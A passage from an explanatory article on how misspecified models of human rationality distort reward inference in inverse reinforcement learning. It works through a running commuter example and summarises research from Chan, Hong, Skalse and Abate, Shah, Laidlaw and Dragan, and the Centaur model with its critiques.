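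expected log-odds of A over B = n × (D_B − D_A)

D_A is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of A's predictions from the real behaviour. It averages log(true probability / predicted probability) over what the person does, and is zero if the predictions are perfect. Only the difference between the two divergences matters, so the observer becomes certain of whichever hypothesis has the smaller divergence, even if both are false.

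This happens with the commuter who cares only about time and believes that jams happen on 10% of mornings. If β is 0.212 and the observer assumes that she knows the true odds, her true reward has a divergence of 0.19. A false reward that includes a pleasure in driving worth six minutes has a divergence of zero, so data from more mornings will increasingly favour it.

Predictive accuracy can also favour the wrong reward because goals often lie far in the future. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. One who understands the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would bring the score below 99%. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the details of her work might reveal the goal, but they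 are wary of relying on this because, for years, the statistical language models that best predicted the next word ignored grammatical structure.

Pooling data from many people, such as the short records that internet services often hold, can also hide what each person does. If seven in ten commuters always drive and the other three always take the train, the pooled data show people driving 70% of the time. An observer who treats this as one person's noisy habit infers a mild preference for driving that none of the commuters has.

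### Simulated people with known biases

In 2021, Chan and colleagues measured how much a wrong model of behaviour distorts the inferred rewards, using simulated people whose true rewards they knew. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, in which every action led to one of two next states at random. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each of these rewards could take four values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated people had the biases introduced earlier as changes to the Bellman equation, such as optimism and limited lookahead. An observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and used exact Bayesian inference to estimate the rewards.

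The score was log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer ends up giving to the true reward. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit. An observer who spreads belief evenly over 64 candidate rewards scores 4.2. An observer who becomes confident in the wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, which is worse than having learned nothing.

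Chan and colleagues found that when an observer treats a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred rewards can be so poor that it is better to keep the prior. The wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves, since results differed little by comparison from one bias to another when the observer modelled each correctly.

In one example, a short-sighted person on a small grid walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes she makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on the whole future concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

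The observer in these comparisons always assumed β = 10, which may have made the errors worse. An observer who also inferred β could have attributed some of the odd behaviour to noise, as with the late paper, and stayed closer to the prior. That observer would have had less false confidence but would not have learned any more about the reward.

An approximate model of the bias often helped. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. So did an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited number of steps.

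### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Chan and colleagues also compared each bias with perfect planning when the observer modelled both correctly. Given enough steps, every bias except the one based on prospect theory had at least one setting at which the observer inferred the reward better than from a perfect planner. This contradicted their expectation that rewards would be easiest to infer from perfect planners. Strong optimism gave the best results with 30 steps. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The statistical comparison used each bias's best setting, so it shows only how much a bias can help inference and not its usual effect.

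The explanation is that a perfect planner often does the same thing under many different rewards. Mutual information measures how much a policy reveals about the reward:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward, measured as entropy, and H(R | π) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the whole policy. Suppose the commuter's pleasure in driving is worth 3, 5, 10 or 50 minutes. If she always takes the better option, she drives every day in all four cases, so the mutual information is zero. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.28, she drives on 57%, 70%, 90% or practically all mornings, respectively, so an observer who knows her policy can work out the value exactly.

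Chan and colleagues prove that an observer can learn arbitrarily more about the reward from a Boltzmann chooser than from a perfect one. For any number of candidate rewards, there is a single choice between two actions where the observer can identify the reward from a Boltzmann chooser's policy but learns nothing about it from a perfect chooser's. The proof assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly, including the probability of mistakes too rare to count.

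Biases without any noise can also be informative. On a five-by-five grid with holes in the ice, a perfect planner walked around a hole to reach a reward of 4 whether a smaller reward nearby was worth 1 or nothing, so its path did not reveal the smaller reward's value. A planner that looked only five steps ahead did reveal it, because it went for the smaller reward only when that reward was worth 1.

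A simulated driving task gave the same result. A driver had to merge into traffic under one of four reward functions, which differed in how heavily they weighted speed. Drivers that planned only a few steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough. Drivers that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward (1 = same direction) | Normalised return from acting on the inferred reward |
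|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The last two columns come from a different inference method, which gives a single best estimate. The log losses are almost exactly those expected if behaviour separated four equally likely rewards into two pairs (0.693), into one reward and a group of three (0.824), or not at all (1.386). So the benefit of short-sightedness here came from one visible difference, whether the car left the road.

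Chan and colleagues simulated people because experimenters can't give a real person a single bias or look up their true reward. Real people have a mixture of biases, some of them not yet discovered. If experimenters inferred the reward from behaviour or asked for it, their own assumptions about bias would affect the answer, so a wrong assumption could look correct when checked against it. The drawback is that each simulated person had one bias that followed an exact formula known to the observer. The extra information is available only to someone with a precise model of the bias, and nobody has one for a real person. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could instead learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they hadn't tried this.

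### Options that the person never had

An observer can understand how someone chooses and still be wrong about what she was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. An observer who wrongly thinks she can still type the forgotten password might infer that she enjoys resetting it.

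The Boltzmann formula divides the weight of the chosen option by the total weight of all the options, so a wrong list of options changes what the choice implies. Freedman and colleagues simulated this on four grids where people crossed patches of lava to reach a goal. The simulated person gave the best demonstration available to her, and the robot interpreted it using a different set of possible demonstrations. The researchers measured regret against a robot that used the right set, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

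| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's list of her options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some she lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some she lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

Each row averages only 24 cases. The median regret was zero in every row, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its best route. The last row's average is high because a few cases had very large regret, with a maximum of 24.7.

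The first two rows are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If a person would choose the same option from either of two sets, mistaking the smaller set for the larger changes the robot's performance by the same amount as the reverse mistake, but in the opposite direction. If both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. In practice they probably aren't equally likely, because people tend to overlook options that are in plain sight.

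Serious errors happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers. Suppose the train isn't running and a commuter who wants to save time can only drive, which takes 42 minutes, or take the bus, which takes 60. She drives. A robot that doesn't know about the bus, and thinks she could have taken the 40-minute train or a 35-minute lift from a neighbour, sees her pick the slowest option every morning. It would naturally conclude that she wants long journeys, when in fact she wants short ones.

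Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have many options, since this makes such reversals less likely, but it isn't a safe rule. In their most realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed she had also considered one that avoided the lava by never going to the goal. Like the peanut robot, this robot assumed too many options, and its regret was 0.666.

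An observer can also be wrong about whether someone is teaching or just doing a task, an error that Freedman and colleagues credit Milli and Dragan (2019) with examining. A person who wants to teach a robot to avoid a wet floor may take an exaggerated detour. If the robot treats the detour as an ordinary walk to the door, it will overestimate how much she minds wet floors. If it treats her ordinary walk as a lesson, it will infer that she hardly minds them.

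### Can a small error in the model do great harm?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a nearly correct model of a person may not give a nearly correct reward, but that it will under certain conditions. They describe the reward by a list of numbers θ, one of which might be the commuter's pleasure in driving, and infer the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one, and error in the model by the divergence between its predictions and the person's behaviour.

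Their Theorem 2 concerns people with a continuous range of actions. Take any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, however small. There is a possible person who stays within this limit in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones observed, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. (Hong and colleagues put the squared error above half of its largest possible value. This can't be right if the inferred θ lies in the middle of the range, but their construction does guarantee about half the largest distance, or a quarter of its square.)

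Suppose the commuter can leave home at any moment, and the observer sees her leave at 13 seconds past 7:42. Early departures suggest that she hates traffic, but she might belong to an unusual group of people who don't mind traffic and have an overwhelming preference for leaving at that second. The preference affects such a short interval that it hardly changes her overall pattern of departures, so the observer's model is almost right about her, even though it is completely wrong about the one departure the observer saw. The proof gives the person a preference like this around every observed action and makes the intervals narrow enough to keep the total error below the limit.

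Real people don't have quirks that match the data someone is about to collect, as Hong and colleagues point out. Their Theorem 3 excludes such cases by requiring strong log-concavity. This means that as θ moves away from its best-fitting value, the log-probability of the observed actions falls at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. The theorem then says

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

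where the divergence is an average over the states that the person visits, calculated at her true reward. With unlimited data, the reason is fairly simple. The true θ, put into the wrong model, fits the person's behaviour worse than a perfect description would, by exactly the divergence. No other θ can beat a perfect description, so the best-fitting one improves on the true one by at most the divergence. And if the fit falls off like a parabola, two values of θ that fit almost equally well must be close together.

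For the commuter who thinks that jams are rare, the divergence is 0.19. If the observer considers only pleasures worth between zero and six minutes, the curvature of the observer's model is at least 0.0094, so the inferred pleasure can be wrong by at most 6.3 minutes. The actual error is six minutes. But if the observer allows for pleasures of up to 50 minutes, the curvature almost vanishes near the top of the range, because someone who enjoys driving that much nearly always drives. The theorem then limits the error only to about 470 minutes, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

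Log-concavity can also fail altogether. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again as the reward keeps rising. Hong and colleagues found a grid of only nine squares that breaks this rule. Going up is the best move there when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They also bound the divergence itself for two biases, false beliefs about transitions and a wrong discount factor. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the multipliers are very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.97 mistaken for 0.98, the bound on the divergence is 500.

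In simulations on three grids and in versions of the Lunar Lander game with continuous controls, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence. The simulated people underestimated how often their moves went wrong, discounted future rewards too steeply, misjudged the craft's acceleration or were still learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people. The reward to be inferred was the position of the landing pad, which the experimenters knew, so they could check the answer. People tended to neglect gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one program to imitate all ten people and used it as a stand-in for a real person. They started with a model that played almost perfectly and gradually mixed in the imitation. As the model's predictions approached the imitation's behaviour, the inferred position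 approached the true one without sudden jumps.

This result is encouraging, and it uses real human mistakes, but the test was easy. The observer had to infer only one number, and the model improved by borrowing directly from the behaviour it was meant to explain. A psychologist who corrects one bias but misses another may not see such steady progress. For example, Kim and colleagues' more accurate model of planning depth left the inferred rewards fairly similar.

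### What each standard model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask exactly which kinds of people a given model can misdescribe without harm. Their observer has unlimited data but assumes planner f when the real planner is g, and so infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) equals the observed policy g(R), where R is the true reward. The error is harmless if R′ has the same best policies as R or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order. Two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, a positive scale factor and changes that move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

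Therefore, f tolerates g only if the real person behaves as the assumed person would with an equivalent reward. Each of the three standard planners tolerates only a short list of models under this condition.

| Assumed planner | When the inferred reward has the right best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
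| Boltzmann choice based on Q\* | If the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | In some cases, with no simple description | Only if nothing but β is wrong |

The middle row shows why the Boltzmann model often works for simple tasks. A person's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as her most frequent action in every state is the best one. The commuter who thinks jams are rare does not meet this condition, because she usually takes the slower option.

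However, the guarantee covers only the best policy. Suppose a woman who cares only about time can choose between a 40-minute train, a 42-minute drive and a 44-minute bicycle ride. She takes the train on 50% of mornings, cycles on 30% and drives on 20%, because she often forgets that she owns a car. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that the train is best but wrongly infers that she prefers cycling to driving. During a train strike, an assistant that relied on this inference would choose the bicycle for her, even though driving is two minutes faster.

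In this framework, a wrong β only rescales the reward, which is harmless unless the observer has already fixed the scale. Suppose the commuter's pleasure in driving is worth five minutes to her and her β is 0.28, but the observer measures rewards in minutes and assumes a β of 0.14. The observer then infers a pleasure worth about eight minutes. For today's journey, the car is the better choice with either figure. If roadworks add five minutes to the drive, she should take the train, but an assistant using the inferred reward would still book the car.

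A wrong discount factor or transition function is worse. If the harmless changes above don't affect a planner's behaviour, the planner isn't robust to an error in either one. This is true of all three standard planners and probably most realistic ones. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor would give a reward with similar best policies, but they left the question for later work.

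### When nearly right isn't good enough

A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) answered this question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replacing the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards. To calculate it, they replace each reward with the smallest one equivalent to it under potential shaping and redistribution, scale both results to length 1 and halve the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

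By this measure, an observer whose discount factor is wrong by any amount has no guarantee of getting within 0.5 of the true reward, as long as actions affect what happens next. The same is true if the transition function is wrong by any amount. A distance of 0.5 means the two scaled rewards are 60 degrees apart, while opposite rewards would be 180 degrees apart.

The earlier two-state example of potential shaping shows how such a small error can matter so much. A woman gets 1 point for each step she stays in state A and nothing for anything else. She discounts with γ = 0.89 and always takes the best action, so she stays in A. The observer assumes γ = 0.9. Potential shaping with a potential of 1,000 for state B produces a second reward function that gives 900 for moving from A to B, −100 for each step spent in B and −1,000 for going back. With γ = 0.9, staying in A is best under both functions,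 so the observer can't tell them apart.

With γ = 0.89, the two rewards have different optimal policies. Under the shaped reward, moving to B and staying there is worth 91 points, while staying in A is worth 9. Shaping cancels out only if the discount factor is right, and an error of 0.01 leaves an extra 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points for each step in B. If the potential is large enough, even a very small error can change the optimal policy.

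Errors about probabilities work the same way. Suppose the observer adds 1,000 minutes' worth of reward to every clear drive and subtracts 4,000 from every drive with a jam. If jams happen on exactly 20% of mornings, the average value of driving doesn't change. If they happen on 21%, it falls by 50 minutes.

Skalse and Abate also consider a person whose behaviour is always very close to the model's predictions. They prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards, so the inferred reward could rank policies in almost exactly the wrong order. The error can arise when people's choices barely depend on their goals. If someone drives on 50.1% of mornings, a tiny error in the model can make a slight preference for the car look like a slight preference for the train. Fixing the overall size of the reward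 doesn't help, because nearly all of it may consist of parts that don't affect which policies are better.

### Why the two groups reach different conclusions

Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures of error. Below, we apply both measures to the commuter's choice between a 42-minute drive and a 40-minute train ride.

| True pleasure in driving | Inferred pleasure | Difference between them | Skalse and Abate's distance | Loss if an assistant acts on the inferred reward |
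|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50 minutes | 47 minutes | 0 | None |
| 1.9 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 1 | 0.1 minutes a morning |
| None | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 | 2 minutes a morning |

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' measure because it can be large when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and small when they rank them in opposite orders, as the first two rows show. Skalse and Abate's own measure compares the order of policies but ignores how much better one policy is than another. In the second row, it therefore reaches its maximum for a mistake that loses the commuter six seconds a day.

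Hong and colleagues compared the numbers directly because an observer usually infers a reward to use it somewhere new, where a difference that is harmless today may do harm. With the 20-minute train imagined earlier, mistaking three minutes of pleasure for 50 would leave the commuter 19 minutes worse off each morning, even though the distance between the two rewards was zero on the old journey.

The groups also make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward, described by a few numbers within a limited range, which excludes the huge potentials in Skalse and Abate's examples. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward function and require a guarantee that holds even for the worst one, including drives worth thousands of minutes that any sensible prior would rule out. They acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the observer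 considers fewer rewards, but the true reward must then be among those considered.

Statisticians have disagreed in a similar way about Bayesian inference in general. Hong and colleagues cite Owhadi and colleagues (2015), who showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and Sprungk (2020), who showed that inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

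For someone inferring a real person's goals, the optimistic theorem is the more useful one because it describes the kind of limited problem people actually try to solve. But it doesn't cover every limited problem. The commuter's case had one unknown number, a narrow range and a modest error in the model, and the observer still recommended the slower journey to a woman who wanted only to save time. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

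## Can a person's biases be learned from data instead of assumed?

An observer who is worried about assuming the wrong model of a person could learn the model from data instead. A planner is a function, and neural networks are good at learning functions from examples, so the observer could train a network on the person's behaviour until it plans as she does, mistakes included. To infer what she wants in a new situation, the observer would then search for the reward function that makes the network produce her behaviour there.

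However, the observer doesn't see her rewards. A network that has to learn both the planner and the rewards can fit her behaviour with almost any combination of the two, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) looked for a few extra assumptions that might make it possible to learn biases from data, then tested whether doing so was worth the effort.

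### Training a network to plan like a person

Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. If the commuter underestimates jams on the way to work, she should also underestimate them on the way to the dentist. They call this a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular tasks. It also isn't enough to identify her goals, because someone with the opposite goals who always picks the worst option would make the same choices, and also plans in the same way everywhere. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

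They used a value iteration network. Ordinary value iteration starts with a guess at the value of every state and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, which spreads the influence of a reward outwards one step at a time. The network does much the same on a grid. In each round, one layer computes the value of every move from the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere, and the next layer keeps the value of the best move. Training sets the weights, so the network can learn the wrong odds of a slip, for example, if they fit the person's behaviour better.

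Every step is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to any weight or reward would alter the predicted policy. It trains the planner by adjusting the weights while the rewards stay fixed, and infers what the person wants by adjusting the rewards while the weights stay fixed.

Algorithm 1 first trains the planner on tasks where the observer knows the rewards, then uses the trained planner to infer the rewards in the other tasks. Algorithm 2 works without known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and uses the network to make a rough estimate of the person's rewards. It then adjusts the network's weights and the estimated rewards together until they fit what she does.

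The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned optimally, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), and a fourth was short-sighted. An overconfident agent overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result, and an underconfident agent underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann formula. The observer saw 8,000 policies from each agent, and Algorithm 1 also received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

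Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly for the rewards it inferred and measuring how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann planner and left it unchanged afterwards. They also tried an exact planner, which solves the soft Bellman equation instead of learning to plan.

| How the observer models the demonstrator | Average for the six agents without noise | Average for the six agents with noise |
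|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 87% | 92% |
| Algorithm 2 (no known rewards) | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% |

Among the networks, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. The gain was largest for the noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom Algorithm 1 earned about 99% and the Boltzmann assumption about 76%. For agents without noise, learning the bias was no better than assuming they had none. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because most of the agents eventually reached the best square, and an assistant that knows where that square is can do well without understanding how the agent got there.

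The exact planner did even better with these agents. It earned 98% when the demonstrator was optimal, while the two learning algorithms earned between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural one was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner was wrong about five of those six and still earned 96%, but with noisy demonstrators it earned only about half as much as the learned planners. Ignoring noise hurt performance far more here than ignoring a bias did. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have beaten the learned planners again, but the comparison didn't include one.

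Shah and colleagues expected better differentiable planners to improve the result, but it isn't clear whether that has happened. Some of the loss may come from their small network, which ran only ten rounds of value iteration. A reward could therefore influence only squares within about ten steps, and a route around the walls of a 14-by-14 grid can be longer than that. A deeper network might fix this, but it would still need the extra assumptions, and it would still have to work on people, who don't supply 8,000 complete policies.

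### The best predictor found the worst rewards

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls and checked how often each method predicted the agents' next moves. The best predictor was a version of Algorithm 2 that skipped the first stage and so never learned to plan optimally. It predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, while the two standard algorithms predicted 62% and 64%. But planning with the rewards it inferred achieved only 2.6% of the maximum reward.

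The exact planner, by contrast, predicted only 26% of the optimal agent's moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, yet its inferred rewards earned 98%. An observer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that learned nothing about the agent's goals.

The figure was 2.6% for all twelve agents. This suggests that the inferred rewards barely depended on what the agents did, and that the network's weights accounted for almost all of the predicted behaviour. The network had apparently come close to the indifferent planner, which follows the same policy whatever the reward. Starting from an optimal planner avoided this, but the researchers chose that starting point because they assumed, rather than learned from data, that people are reasonably good at getting what they want.

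### A prior over habits

Shah and colleagues thought observers would need a compromise between learning everything and assuming everything. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a small change to the usual model, learning a separate β for each state. The model can then describe a commuter who takes more care over travel than over lunch. But only the product of β and the difference in value can be inferred from choices, so if β can take any positive value in every state, an isolated choice shows which option she prefers but not by how much.

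Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, keep a single β and apply the exponential to whole policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average. The formula models behaviour as if the person chose a policy once, with better policies more likely, and then stuck to it. It also needs a starting distribution, which sets the weight of each policy before rewards are considered. Laidlaw and Dragan chose one that gives more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

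This makes a person's mistakes correlated, so an observer can learn them. Suppose the observer knows that the commuter cares only about time, and β is 0.42 per minute. The Boltzmann formula gives a 30% chance that she drives tomorrow, however often she has driven before. If we apply the policy distribution to a single morning's reward, with Laidlaw and Dragan's setting for consistency, the chance starts at 36%, rises to 81% after she drives once and reaches 95% after four drives in a row.

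The model also avoids the Boltzmann formula's error of counting one mistake twenty times. After twenty drives in a row, it favours a pleasure in driving worth five minutes over no pleasure by only about 2.6 to 1, as it should if she made a single decision. But another hundred mornings would hardly change this ratio. The observer would learn her policy almost exactly, but one policy in one situation is a single piece of evidence about her reward.

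A real task has too many possible policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers and returns the probability of each action, so each list defines a complete policy. Training rewards the network for producing policies that do well and differ from one another. This step uses the reward function and a simulator but no human data. They then train a second network on 50,000 policies drawn from the first to predict a player's next action from the actions so far.

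The policy distribution was tested on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. On three kitchen layouts, neither the Boltzmann model nor a program that had learned on its own to play optimally predicted players' actions better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games. It adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes. When a player kept making the same poor move in the same place, it learned to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a better one.

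These results look a little too good because most of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model can score well just by predicting that the player will do nothing. This is why a distribution over random policies, which ignored the reward, did about as well as the full method. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions, the random policies predicted badly and the Boltzmann model improved, but the full method still beat both.

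They also trained robot cooks to work with players drawn from each model. Robots trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model in all three kitchens, though they didn't always match robots trained with human data. The human partner in this test was a program that imitated people. Giving a robot a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the model's main attraction is the chance to learn someone's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that robots with memory may be harder to train.

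Throughout, the observer knew that the players wanted to deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model which can't explain behaviour when the reward is known has no chance of inferring an unknown reward, and they expect their model, which predicts behaviour better, to infer rewards better too. The first claim is persuasive, but they left the second for later work, and the tests with moved walls are a reason to check it.

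### Ten thousand gambles

Algorithm 1 needs many choices for which the observer knows the rewards. Psychologists have many such choices, because they set the payoffs in their experiments.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset. Participants received real money for one of their choices, picked at random. The researchers then trained neural networks with different restrictions. One had to follow expected utility theory but could learn any utility curve. Another had to follow prospect theory, with freely learned curves for both payoffs and probabilities. A third could use all the information about both gambles in any way.

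They measured how often each network correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose, using pairs it hadn't seen in training. Expected utility scored 81.4%, prospect theory 82.3% and the unrestricted network 84.8%. A version that blends two utility curves and two probability curves, depending on the gambles on offer, reached 84.2% and is much easier to interpret. With as little data as earlier experiments had, theories written by people predicted better than the flexible networks, which overtook them only as the data grew.

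The reason for the gap of about three points matters to anyone inferring rewards. The unrestricted network did better mainly because how much people liked one gamble depended on what the other offered. The Boltzmann formula gives the car the same value whether the alternative is a train or a bicycle. If people judge journeys as they judge these gambles, the car may have no fixed value to infer.

Even a model that predicted choices perfectly wouldn't separate goals from mistakes. For example, one of the learned utility curves gives losses more weight than gains, and two explanations predict the same choices. People may really mind losing $10 more than they enjoy winning $10, in which case an assistant should respect that preference. Or they may overreact to losses that they would barely notice a week later, in which case an assistant might help by ignoring the extra weight.

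### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended the approach well beyond gambles. They turned the records of 160 psychology experiments into text, including the instructions, every choice and all feedback. The dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict what each participant did next, and called the result Centaur.

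For participants left out of the training, Centaur's average error (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual response) was 0.44. The error was 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. A model that gave every actual response a probability of 64% would have an error of 0.44, and one that gave 57% would have an error of 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did better on an experiment in which a story about magic carpets replaced the original one about spaceships, and on a task with three options when the closest tasks in its training had two.

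A model can predict a person's next choice well without using any information about the task, because people often repeat themselves. The rule "she will do the same as yesterday" predicts a commuter with a fixed habit very well, but it includes nothing about time, traffic or pleasure. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, a preprint by Xie and Zhu, reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even when the researchers removed the task, but did worse than those models on some tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

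*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) took the four tasks where Centaur had done best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that followed instructions would have obeyed and predicted people's choices terribly, but Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It did worse than with the real instructions, so it wasn't ignoring the instructions completely.

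Letting the model make all the choices itself can also expose a shortcut. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur on a task with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After fifty turns the odds swapped. A person normally switches machines within a few turns. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that now paid out less often. Llama without the extra training behaved more naturally, though it was worse at predicting the next choice.

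The two teams disagree about a second task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, choosing on its own, earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left didn't affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. The two teams looked at different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement.

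Some critics object to the whole aim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be trained just as well on data that didn't come from people. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that Centaur recalls far too many digits and produces superhuman reaction times.

The more immediate problem for an observer inferring goals is that Centaur has no separate reward function. Shah and colleagues' network takes a reward as an input, so the observer can vary that reward until the network's output matches the behaviour. Centaur takes a description of a situation and returns a choice. The observer could describe different payoffs in the text and see which ones make the commuter's behaviour likely, but this assumes that Centaur responds to payoffs as people do. Its results with the swapped slot machines and the false instructions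 make that doubtful.

A large predictor may be more useful as a guide for people who write explicit models. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts. They looked for choices that their large predictor, Centaur, predicted well and a simpler rule got wrong. In those cases, people had often chosen the product the better expert favoured, even though the other had more good ratings. A revised rule that combines expert quality with the number of good ratings fitted as well as Centaur (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better), and people can see how it works. Someone still has to decide whether trusting the better expert is a sensible preference or a bias.

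### From the laboratory to the road

The accuracy of a planner learned in an experiment depends on the assumption that participants want only what the experimenter pays for. They may also want to finish quickly, relieve their boredom or enjoy a gamble. If the observer treats the payoff as the whole reward, the learned planner will include the effects of these other wishes as if they were biases. An observer who uses that planner elsewhere will then correct for something the person actually wants.

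The biases may also change with the setting. Peterson and colleagues found that people exaggerated small probabilities much less than prospect theory usually implies, and they attribute this partly to the wider range of gambles in their study. If changing the gambles can shrink a bias, there is little reason to expect the bias to stay the same when people drive on a motorway. Centaur's success with new stories and new tasks is some evidence that patterns of choice carry over, but only from one experiment to another. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data come mostly from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, and leave out anything that can't be expressed in text.

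Suppose researchers invite the commuter to a laboratory and offer her the choice she faces every morning, but with the minutes spent in a waiting room. She can wait 40 minutes for certain, or take an 80% chance of 30 minutes and a 20% chance of 90. She gambles on 30% of trials, so the researchers conclude that she cares about time, is risk-neutral and chooses with a β of 0.42. On the road she takes the same gamble on 70% of mornings. Using the planner they learned in the laboratory, they infer that the pleasure of driving is worth four minutes to her.

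But she would behave exactly this way if she cared only about time and believed that jams happen on 13% of mornings. In the laboratory the researchers told her the odds, so her choices there could not show how she misjudges the odds on the road.

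## What extra evidence or assumptions can separate reward from rationality?

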